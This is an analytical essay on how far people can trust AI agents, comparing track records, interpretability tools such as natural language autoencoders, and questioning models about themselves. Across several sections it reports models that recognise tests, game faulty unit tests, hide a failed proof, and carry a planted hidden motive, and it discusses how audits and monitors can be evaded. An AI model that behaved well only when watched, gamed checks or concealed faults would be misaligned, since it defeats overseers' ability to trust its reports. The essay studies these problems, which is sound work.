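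Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said this was the hint that helped.

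Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour using general ideas about causes, and are right when the real cause is obvious. Their conclusion closely resembles the worry that a language model describes itself from general knowledge. They admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

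Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% by any measure. Some of their reasons cited features that only the rejected face had. Raters found the explanations for switched photographs as confident and detailed as those for real choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches.

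More recent experiments suggest that people notice more switches than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of photographs, switched eight of each person's choices, and gave them five seconds to look before explaining. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time, but afterwards they correctly identified 84%. Their pupils also widened at switched pictures they had said nothing about. Ten people never mentioned a switch, and nine of them said they had thought it was part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. Their false explanations came from going along with the situation, so better self-knowledge would not have corrected them. The set-up was slower than Johansson's card trick and computerised, so the results don't prove that the earlier participants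 noticed too.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) challenges Nisbett and Wilson more directly. In three of its five studies, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Other people, who saw all of someone's choices and were paid for accuracy, described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people have some privileged access to how they choose. However, these participants were weighing listed attributes, whereas the stocking shoppers did not suspect that position mattered.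 People may judge influences well only when they know to consider them.

So it is too strong to say that human introspection is simply poor. Some self-knowledge also matters a great deal in a doctor. A surgeon with steady hands would still be dangerous if she never referred a difficult case to a colleague. The comparison with people shows that someone can deserve trust without accurately explaining why she acts as she does, but it gives much less reason to think that she could do without a sense of her limits.

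### Is it a double standard?

According to Durán and Jongsma, John Zerilli and colleagues argue that medical AI need not be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that no one can effectively inspect a human decision. People usually accept the explanation a doctor gives afterwards, though the stocking experiment shows how unreliable such explanations can be.

Requiring more than a record of reliability can also do harm. Suppose a program misses 4% of tumours and the available radiologists miss 6%. A hospital that refuses to use the program until someone has verified its self-knowledge will miss 20 more tumours in every 1,000.

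However, a test can prove less about a machine than about a person. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, observe that human abilities tend to come together. Someone who can explain a disease well can usually also predict its course, so testing one ability gives evidence of the other. A language model's answers come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, so success at one task is weaker evidence that it will do well at a related one. An exam that is adequate for medical students may therefore not be enough to assess a model, even if the model gets the same mark.

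One pilot's bad habit endangers the people on her own flights, but thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. A pilot also has a personal stake in flying safely, because she can lose her licence and is on the plane herself.

These differences are real, but they do not show that AI needs self-knowledge where people don't. Both can be held to the same standard, which is evidence good enough for the stakes, though a machine may need more evidence to meet it. It would be a double standard to have that extra evidence and still reject the system only because it could not explain itself.

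### Reliance with nobody responsible

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists need more from one another than good performance. No scientist can check everything her colleagues do, so she trusts them to be honest and follow accepted procedures, and they are held responsible if they don't. She can use an instrument she does not understand because somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. Many AI systems' calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. Koskinen concludes that scientists' reliance on such systems is "blind" and criticises Durán and Formanek for ignoring the difference between trust and reliance.

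People can take responsibility for the evidence about a thing without understanding its mechanism, and relying on good evidence is not blind. Nobody fully understands how lithium works, but the manufacturer answers for its purity, regulators for judging the trials, and doctors for prescribing it. Lithium is a better counterexample than the MRI scanner, which Durán and Jongsma say doctors answer for without fully understanding it. The scanner's engineers do understand it, so that example doesn't meet the objection.

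Koskinen could reply that a coding agent, unlike lithium, makes choices. It might decide that a faster search is worth a small risk of showing out-of-date prices, although nobody at the company had considered that trade-off. The company can forbid the trade-offs it foresees and take responsibility for the rest, but it will then be responsible for decisions that no person made. Verified self-knowledge would not solve this problem, because an agent could describe its trade-offs perfectly and still be unable to take responsibility for them.

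### The unusual case

Queloz and Beckmann raise a different objection. They imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, but the doctor needs to know whether it is right about *this* patient. She could check its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she is asking the model. They conclude that she has to ask whether the model has understood the disease, and that the answer depends on the process inside the model that produced its diagnosis.

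Defenders of the reliability view have a partial answer. Testers can collect puzzling cases whose diagnoses later became certain and see how the model does on them. They can also train a separate program to predict which of the model's answers are wrong, as Xiao and colleagues did with exam questions. Both methods give the doctor something more specific than an overall score. They are least useful for patients unlike any in the collection, who are some of the patients she most wants help with.

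Even if Queloz and Beckmann are right, it does not follow that the model must know itself. They want to know whether it contains sound procedures and uses them, and investigators could find that out even if the model had no information about those procedures.

### What a clean record leaves open

Durán's definition requires a system to be right "most of the time", which is too weak for many jobs. An agent that destroyed the customer database once in 10,000 changes would almost always be right. Paul Humphreys, another defender of reliabilism, calls such failures "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

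Simple testing is poor at ruling them out. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *np* is about 3, and *p* is about 3/*n*.

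| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate may well be zero. But the tests alone can't exclude 1,000 failures in a million uses. (Vercel's 671 clean changes would give 0.45% by this rule. Its own figure of 0.6% is higher because a two-sided confidence interval is a little wider.)

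Testers need fewer tests if they know which changes are dangerous. Suppose only database migrations can destroy customer data, and one change in 500 is a migration. If the agent completes 3,000 test migrations without a failure, its failure rate per migration is at most about 0.1%, or two failures per million changes. Testers who picked changes at random would need 1.5 million tests to establish the same limit. The smaller number of tests is enough only if nothing except a migration can destroy the data.

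Companies that use copies of the same model can also pool their results. A thousand companies that each made 230 unreviewed changes a week, as Vercel does, would make three million in about three months, faster than any pilot could build up experience. But the companies would be running the risk while they measured it, and their results would not be fully independent, since one unusual event could make many copies fail together.

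### New conditions

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that future tasks resemble the tests. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Koskinen describes a more extreme failure, caused by a small, colourful patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. Anyone can print the patch and place it in a scene, and image classifiers then label the scene a toaster, whatever else is in it. Testers would never have found this weakness with ordinary photographs, however many they used.

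Defenders of the reliability view can treat every record as limited to the conditions that produced it. The company would repeat its tests whenever the developer updated the model, and start with low-stakes work whenever it gave the agent a new kind of job. For this reason, Durán counts testing on unfamiliar data as a reliability indicator. These precautions work well against changes that somebody notices. To deal with unnoticed changes, the company needs either a separate monitor or an agent that recognises when a task is unfamiliar, and the second option makes some self-knowledge useful again.

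### Systems that recognise tests

A record can mislead even when the test tasks are exactly like the real ones. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test 3,000 times without learning this.

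A language model may recognise that it is being tested even if no one designed it to. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave differently, but it makes different behaviour possible. This also complicates the case for self-knowledge, because the more accurately a system understands its own situation, the better able it is to behave well only when it is being watched.

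The company can partly solve this problem by checking real work. It could let the agent's changes go live, then have engineers examine a random 5% of them in detail. The agent could not predict which changes they would examine, because they would choose only after it had finished. If it knew about the audits, it would have a reason to behave well every time.

This works for harm that people can find and repair afterwards. It does not protect against a first failure that nobody can undo, or against an agent that misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity, such as access to the company's bank account. Testers would have to stage that opportunity, and the agent might again recognise the test. It might also not say so, which is one reason some researchers look for signs of that recognition in a model's activations.

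## The case for inspecting the system's internals

If an agent can recognise a test without revealing that it has, a clean record proves less than it seems to, and questioning the agent helps only if it answers honestly. On the inspection view, people should examine its weights and activations instead. The best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he compared looking for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but nobody should depend on them.

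Activations are a more promising place to look because they produce the behaviour. An agent that deliberately hides a faulty change must register that the change is faulty, or it could not pick out what to hide. It also probably has less control over its activations than over its words. Developers train chatbots to sound friendly and honest, but they rarely train the activations to look a particular way.

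Amodei wants to keep interpretability out of training. He compares it to a test set, the examples that engineers hold back during training so they can measure a model fairly afterwards. If a developer trained a model until its activations looked honest, the model might only learn to produce honest-looking activations, which would make the check worthless.

Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably catch a model's tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Amodei thought it would more likely take five to ten years. Even a perfect scan for deceit would miss a bug that the agent had honestly overlooked.

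### Concepts, beliefs and goals

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that a list of the concepts active in a model doesn't tell an inspector enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if an engineer knows that the coding agent represents the whole sentence "the backups are gone", they still need to know whether the agent believes this, wants it, or is supposing it in order to plan ahead.

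Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a separate program keeps a running list of a system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. People who deny that AI systems have minds can still accept the proposal, because it only requires the systems to have goals and representations in a loose sense that applies even to thermostats.

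Philosophers mostly explain what a pattern of activations represents by the information it carries, meaning what it reliably occurs with, and by how the system uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues found evidence of both in a network that plays the board game Othello. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the state of each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations so that a black piece would read as white, the network's moves suited the altered board.

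Such checks are much harder for a commercial agent. Each fact needs its own probe, and training one requires knowing the right answers, but nobody has a list of an agent's true goals. A probe also won't find a goal that no one thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into combinations of a few patterns from a dictionary of millions, don't need a target chosen in advance. But Chalmers points out that they are better at finding concepts than whole beliefs or goals.

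### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method for describing a model's activations in whole sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the model they want to study, called the target. The target computes in stages called layers, and at each layer it produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of text. The NLA turns the activation from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the target, into a few lines of English, then turns the English back into an activation.

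One copy becomes the verbalizer. The researchers insert the activation into a gap in its prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets describing the activation. The other copy becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

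The researchers score the pair by how far the guess lands from the original. If *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, the loss is

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the ordinary squared distance between the two lists of numbers. To make this easier to read, they compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

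A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

Plain copies of the target do badly at first, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began training with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and wrote notes on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cutoff. The researchers then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these notes from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the notes. This typically brings the variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

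After that, the two copies train together without any notes. The verbalizer writes descriptions of activations, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from them. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to close matches, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor. A penalty keeps the verbalizer near its warm-start style to stop the pair from settling on a private code. The finished NLAs, for three Claude models, explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the pair was probably not using a code. But no step in the training rewards the verbalizer for writing true descriptions.

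### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used an NLA to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before anything in the message hinted at it. The message later mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. This is the most convincing of their findings because the training data is a record independent of both the model and the NLA.

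Another case is relevant to anyone who relies on an agent to report its own test results. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, also indicated that the early answer had outweighed the tool's. The explanations mentioned deception too, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive anyone. Their interpretation may be right, but the attribution graph isn't enough to confirm it.

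The researchers also checked explanations by editing them. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the explanation suggested that it was planning to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran, much as in concept injection. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

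In a harder test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. The training gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and the auditor had to find the hidden motive behind them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, even without access to the training data, and in under 3% without an NLA.

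### Awareness of tests that the model did not mention

The audit also covered evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. In one transcript, it chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention that the scenario might be a test. Yet an NLA explanation contained the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

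To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random positions in each of the model's transcripts and generated an explanation for each position. An AI grader looked for references to a test in these explanations, and one reference was enough to mark the transcript as aware. The grader agreed 97% of the time with two of the researchers, who graded 186 explanations by hand.

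By this measure, the rate of test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion. The rate was 16% on tests of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. It was under 1% on real conversations with Claude. One flagged position in 50 was enough to mark a conversation, so a method prone to false positives would have marked many more of them.

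Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. It was generally higher on tests than on real use. On all six sets of tests they tried, it also rose when they added an activation pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted the pattern. They then rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, for instance by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven sets they rewrote, although some of the drops were small enough to be noise.

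These checks show that the NLA picks up a real difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the checks don't show that this difference is a *belief*. A state that registered only artificial wording or exam-style formatting would have responded in the same way. The distinction matters to a company that relies on test results. If the agent only registers the format of an exam, its behaviour might be the same without that state. To find out, testers would have to suppress the state and see whether the agent behaved worse.

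The percentages are also useful only for comparisons. A rate of 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested, and checking more positions would probably raise the rate. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright, apparently because 50 positions are a small sample of a response thousands of words long.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

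NLA explanations contain a lot of false detail. One explanation of the couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than specific ones, and that claims recurring at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Engineers can catch false claims about the text by rereading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was planning that way.

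Šekrst and Geld explain that better reconstruction need not bring truer descriptions, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to *identify* the activation. Similarly, a librarian can find a book by its shelf mark even if the label also carries a false summary of the plot. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose warm start used entirely implausible notes. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

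*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from a closely related method by Chalnev. That method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better. So the variance explained does not indicate how much of an explanation to believe. The reassuring evidence comes from outside the NLA, such as from the training data in the Russian case.

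NLAs also have limited coverage. Each one reads a single layer, and in the hidden-motive test, versions that read a later layer never mentioned the scoring program, though they did pick up particular habits. Describing each activation takes around 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so it is impractical to read every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, a length that a coding agent can easily exceed in an afternoon.

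Some of this will improve. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended NLAs to several layers and longer transcripts and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that training for too long can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the target model to be easier to decode. A developer who tried this would need to preserve the independence that Amodei wants.

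### What a clean scan would prove

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that inspection was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind. Nanda accepts that a deceptive system could say whatever people want to hear, but he objects that enthusiasts for inspection demand near-certainty from behavioural tests but not from their own tools.

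The tools for inspecting a model's internals miss some things and misdescribe others, and researchers have no known correct answers to measure progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside the tidy mechanisms that researchers prefer to study. A clever enough system might even learn to arrange its internals so that the tools could not read them. Above all, Nanda doubts that anyone could prove the *absence* of deception, because an inspector who finds none may have missed it.

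Suppose one model in ten has a motive as well hidden as the one Anthropic planted in the hidden-motive test, and an auditor finds such motives 15% of the time with no false alarms. A clean audit would lower the chance that a given model has such a motive from 10% to 8.6%. If the auditor found them 90% of the time, a clean audit would lower it to about 1.1%. At the 15% rate, the company would learn very little from a clean audit, though it would learn a great deal if the auditor found something.

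One reader replied to Nanda that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another answered that existing explanations covered at best 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they addressed. A better defense of inspection compares it with simply asking the model. Asking has worked surprisingly well in some experiments, but the models in those experiments had not been through the intensive refinement that companies give their products. A commercial model's answers may be much less reliable than those in the experiments, while its internals may have changed less.

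Nanda still wants inspection as one of several imperfect defences, since even a weak check is useful if it fails in different cases from the others. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team now judges its methods on concrete safety tasks instead of pursuing a complete understanding of models. He later added a note saying that Amodei had not called inspection the *only* reliable way to detect deception, so their remaining disagreement is about how reliable it can become. The results so far are closer to Nanda's forecast than to Anthropic's goal for 2027.

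### Do people need explanations at all?

Some critics think the search for explanations is itself a mistake. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for often building a second, simpler model to explain a complicated one to its users. They argue that if the second model were completely faithful to the first, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no such explanation. Otherwise, the second model's explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify what a system produces.

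Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that explanations are neither sufficient nor necessary. An explanation can mislead, and a good one may show that nobody should use the system. People can also be justified in using a tool without being able to explain how it works, as doctors are when they prescribe lithium.

The critics are right about necessity, but their dilemma does not make partial explanations useless. Engineers can test these explanations one claim at a time, as Anthropic's researchers did when they removed the vodka from the message. Afroogh and colleagues leave room for technical study of a model's internals. They mainly criticize explanations meant to win users' trust, which have a different purpose from an inspector's search for faults an agent may be hiding.

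In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose grading interpretation methods. The lowest grade requires a method to reflect the model's actual workings and be useful for the task. Higher grades require independent expert review, stable results and success on dozens of varied tasks, and the top grade goes to methods whose insights people have confirmed through new experiments or data. Sanchez and Yu warn that a fragile method is worse than useless because it creates a false sense of security. The discovery of the faulty Russian training data comes close to meeting the top grade. The claim that Opus 4.6 *believed* it was in a test has much weaker support.

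### Is it inspection or self-report?

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under inspection, and Anthropic describes the idea as training Claude "to explain its own activations". If the company shouldn't trust an agent's reports about itself, it is fair to question reports from a model that started as a copy of that agent.

The verbalizer sees one activation and not the conversation, so it has less opportunity than a chatbot to work out a plausible story, and nobody asks it leading questions. Its training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the activation, whereas a chatbot's training rewards answers that people like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even when the target would lie. This is plausible but uncertain, because the verbalizer is a copy of the target and could inherit a habit of concealment.

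The verbalizer also has knowledge of its own. In the hidden-motive test, the researchers made the NLA from the model they were auditing. That model had learned about its scoring program's errors from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study, so the verbalizer had learned about them too. When an explanation named the study, that detail may have come from the activation, or it may have come from the verbalizer's memory. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* likewise argues that explanations can draw on the verbalizer's own processing instead of the target's.

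A fairer test uses a verbalizer that was never trained on the secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers built for four ordinary models to altered copies, each with an adapter that made it hint at a secret word without saying it. Across twelve such copies, the explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, though some of the words might have been guessable from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead verbalized the difference between the altered and original models' activations, which should remove much of what the text alone reveals, and recovered the secret word for most of the altered models.

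A verbalizer can reveal information about another model, but it can also add content that didn't come from that model. An explanation becomes evidence about the target model when someone shows that it changes with the target's state, or confirms it another way. Šekrst and Geld warn that without such checks, a regulator might treat the explanation as testimony, or take the absence of a worrying explanation as proof that nothing is wrong.

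Inspection both helps the self-knowledge view and poses a problem for it. If Opus 4.6 contained accurate information that it was in a test, then outsiders verified self-knowledge that it never reported. But inspection can also reveal traits that a system has no information about. Chalmers discusses a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people, and points out that a system can flatter without any concept of flattery. An inspector who found that pattern in an agent would learn something important about whether to trust it, even if the agent did not know this about itself.

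Defenders of the reliability view can treat an NLA or a probe as one more monitor and ask how often it has been right. They can also point out that the company may be unable to inspect anything, because only the developer can see the activations of most commercial models. The company would then be relying on the developer's account.

Anthropic's practice comes closest to the corroboration view. Its researchers treat NLA explanations as leads that may be wrong, then look for support in training data, attribution graphs and experiments. If that is a reasonable way to treat explanations from a copy of the model, the company could treat the agent's own statements the same way, and those are much easier to obtain.

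## The case for asking the system and checking its answers

A court hears a witness's account and compares it with the phone records without waiting for a psychologist to certify her memory. On the corroboration view, the company can do the same with its coding agent by asking whether it skipped any tests and then checking the log. The view treats a self-report as a kind of testimony, the philosophers' term for telling someone that something is so.

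Testimony fails when the speaker is mistaken or doesn't say what she believes. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) introduces the subject through these two failures. A good witness is therefore both competent and sincere, and an agent can be one without the other. According to the system card, the safety report released with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic accidentally gave the model a false theorem to prove during training. In its written reasoning, the model found a counterexample and concluded that no proof was possible, but it then gave a respectable-looking proof without mentioning the problem.

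### Believing a speaker by default

Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may believe a speaker. Reductionists say she needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who trace their view to Thomas Reid in the 18th century, say she may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry gives examples for both sides. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about him. Small children learn from their parents long before they can check whether their parents are reliable. On the other side, Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and says that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens'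 friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but it would be irrational to believe it.

An AI system's account of itself is closer to the notebook. The traveller knows a lot about people, including that they usually know their own streets and seldom lie about them. Reid thought that humans naturally tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when a speaker is not to be trusted. Neither idea carries over to a program trained to predict text and then to produce answers that raters prefer. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use with familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. A fluent, specific answer is some evidence that a person knows the subject, but a language model can produce one with or without that knowledge.

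That gives the company a positive reason for doubt, and non-reductionists accept that such reasons can cancel the default right to believe. So both sides should want independent evidence here, even if they disagree about the examples of strangers and hotels.

People who rely on an AI system's reports about itself should want evidence of its reliability on each topic. An agent might be reliable about which files it edited but very unreliable about why it edited them. Local reductionists take this position on testimony, asking whether a particular speaker is reliable on a particular subject. Critics object that this standard is too demanding for ordinary life, but it is much easier to meet with software, because a company can put the same question to thousands of fresh copies of an agent, with no memory of earlier trials, and compare their answers with the logs.

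Some philosophers would deny that this is testimony. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", because it is not a speaker who takes responsibility for what it says. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* proposes treating AI *as if* it were a human testifier where that is useful. The company doesn't need to settle this, since people learn the temperature from a thermometer, which doesn't testify either. The company needs to know whether the agent gives a particular answer more often when the answer is true than when it is false.

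### What a denial is worth

Suppose one agent in ten has a hidden problem, such as a habit of quietly disabling tests that fail. An engineer asks an agent whether it has any such habit, and it says no. Sound agents deny it 99% of the time. If faulty agents deny it with probability *d*, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of a problem after a denial = 0.10*d* / (0.10*d* + 0.90 × 0.99)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 agents, 100 are faulty. Of the 900 sound ones, 891 deny having a problem and 9 wrongly report one.

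| How often faulty agents deny it | Faulty agents among all that deny | Chance of a problem after a denial | Chance of a problem after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 of 981 | 9.2% | 53% |
| 20% | 20 of 911 | 2.2% | 90% |

In the top row, the denial barely changes the engineer's original estimate of 10%. In the bottom row, it changes her estimate far more than the clean audit in the earlier example, which left it at 8.6%. The agents give the same denial in both rows, but the estimates differ because a faulty agent would give it more often in the top row.

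An admission is useful even from agents that nearly always deny having a problem. In the top row, it raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 53%, which easily justifies an afternoon's investigation. This depends on sound agents rarely admitting to problems they don't have. If they did so as often as faulty agents admit to real ones, 10% of the time, the engineer would learn nothing from an admission.

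Asking again adds almost nothing if an agent has a settled habit of concealment, because it will deny the problem every time. Ten denials from top-row agents would bring the chance down to about 4% only if the denials were independent.

Training can also make denials uninformative. If a developer rewards a model for sounding untroubled, faulty and sound versions will learn the same answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this worry about Anthropic's welfare assessments in *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, observing that the model answered questions about its welfare as if it had learned how to answer them. A later post, *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 called its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time. The disclaimer may well be true, but it accompanies nearly every answer, so it can't help anyone identify the bad ones.

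The company therefore needs an estimate of *d*. Researchers can get one by planting faults in models and counting how many models report them when asked, although the results may not apply to natural faults.

### What asking can find

Asking a system about itself takes little effort. Binder, Chua and colleagues, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, hope that people could ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analysing its internals, though they got accurate answers only on simple tasks. Asking is also open to anyone who can use a chatbot, unlike reading activations.

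In an experiment relevant to the coding agent, Anthropic gave models programming tasks with a hidden flaw, such as a faulty test, that made an honest solution impossible. With no special instructions, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each cheated on 51% of the tasks, for instance by writing code that returned the expected answer to the faulty test. Anthropic then added a few sentences that forbade this and asked the model to speak up if the task was unreasonable or a test was wrong. Opus 4's rate fell to 19% and Sonnet 4's to 7%, but the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 78% to 80%.

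The added sentences combined a prohibition with an invitation to report, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the invitation. All three models are also much less capable than today's. But the result fairly represents asking in general, which takes very little effort and sometimes helps a lot, though nobody can tell which models it works on without checking.

Open questions can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. An agent asked "Is there anything about this job I should know?" might mention that two customers share an account number, which no one would have written a test for.

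Eleos AI Research, a small non-profit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, has defended asking models about themselves while openly acknowledging the method's weaknesses. In 2025 it published *Why Model Self-Reports Are Insufficient — and Why We Studied Them Anyway*. Parker (2026) summarises the argument in *Not a Self-Report*, an essay co-written with a Claude model. There is no strong independent evidence that language models have any welfare to report, and no obvious mechanism by which they could report it reliably if they do. Even a model that can introspect might base its answers on what people have written about inner life. Eleos still thinks interviews can reveal warning signs and things that need improvement, provided people treat them as one input among many.

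Eleos's interviews with Claude Opus 4, summarised in the system card, show why it was cautious. Simple changes to the prompt would lead the model either to insist that it was a person or to dismiss itself as a pattern-matching system. Eleos concluded that such interviews give "some limited evidence". It said, for example, that consistent and spontaneous expressions of distress would concern it, and it expected interviews to become more useful as models became more coherent.

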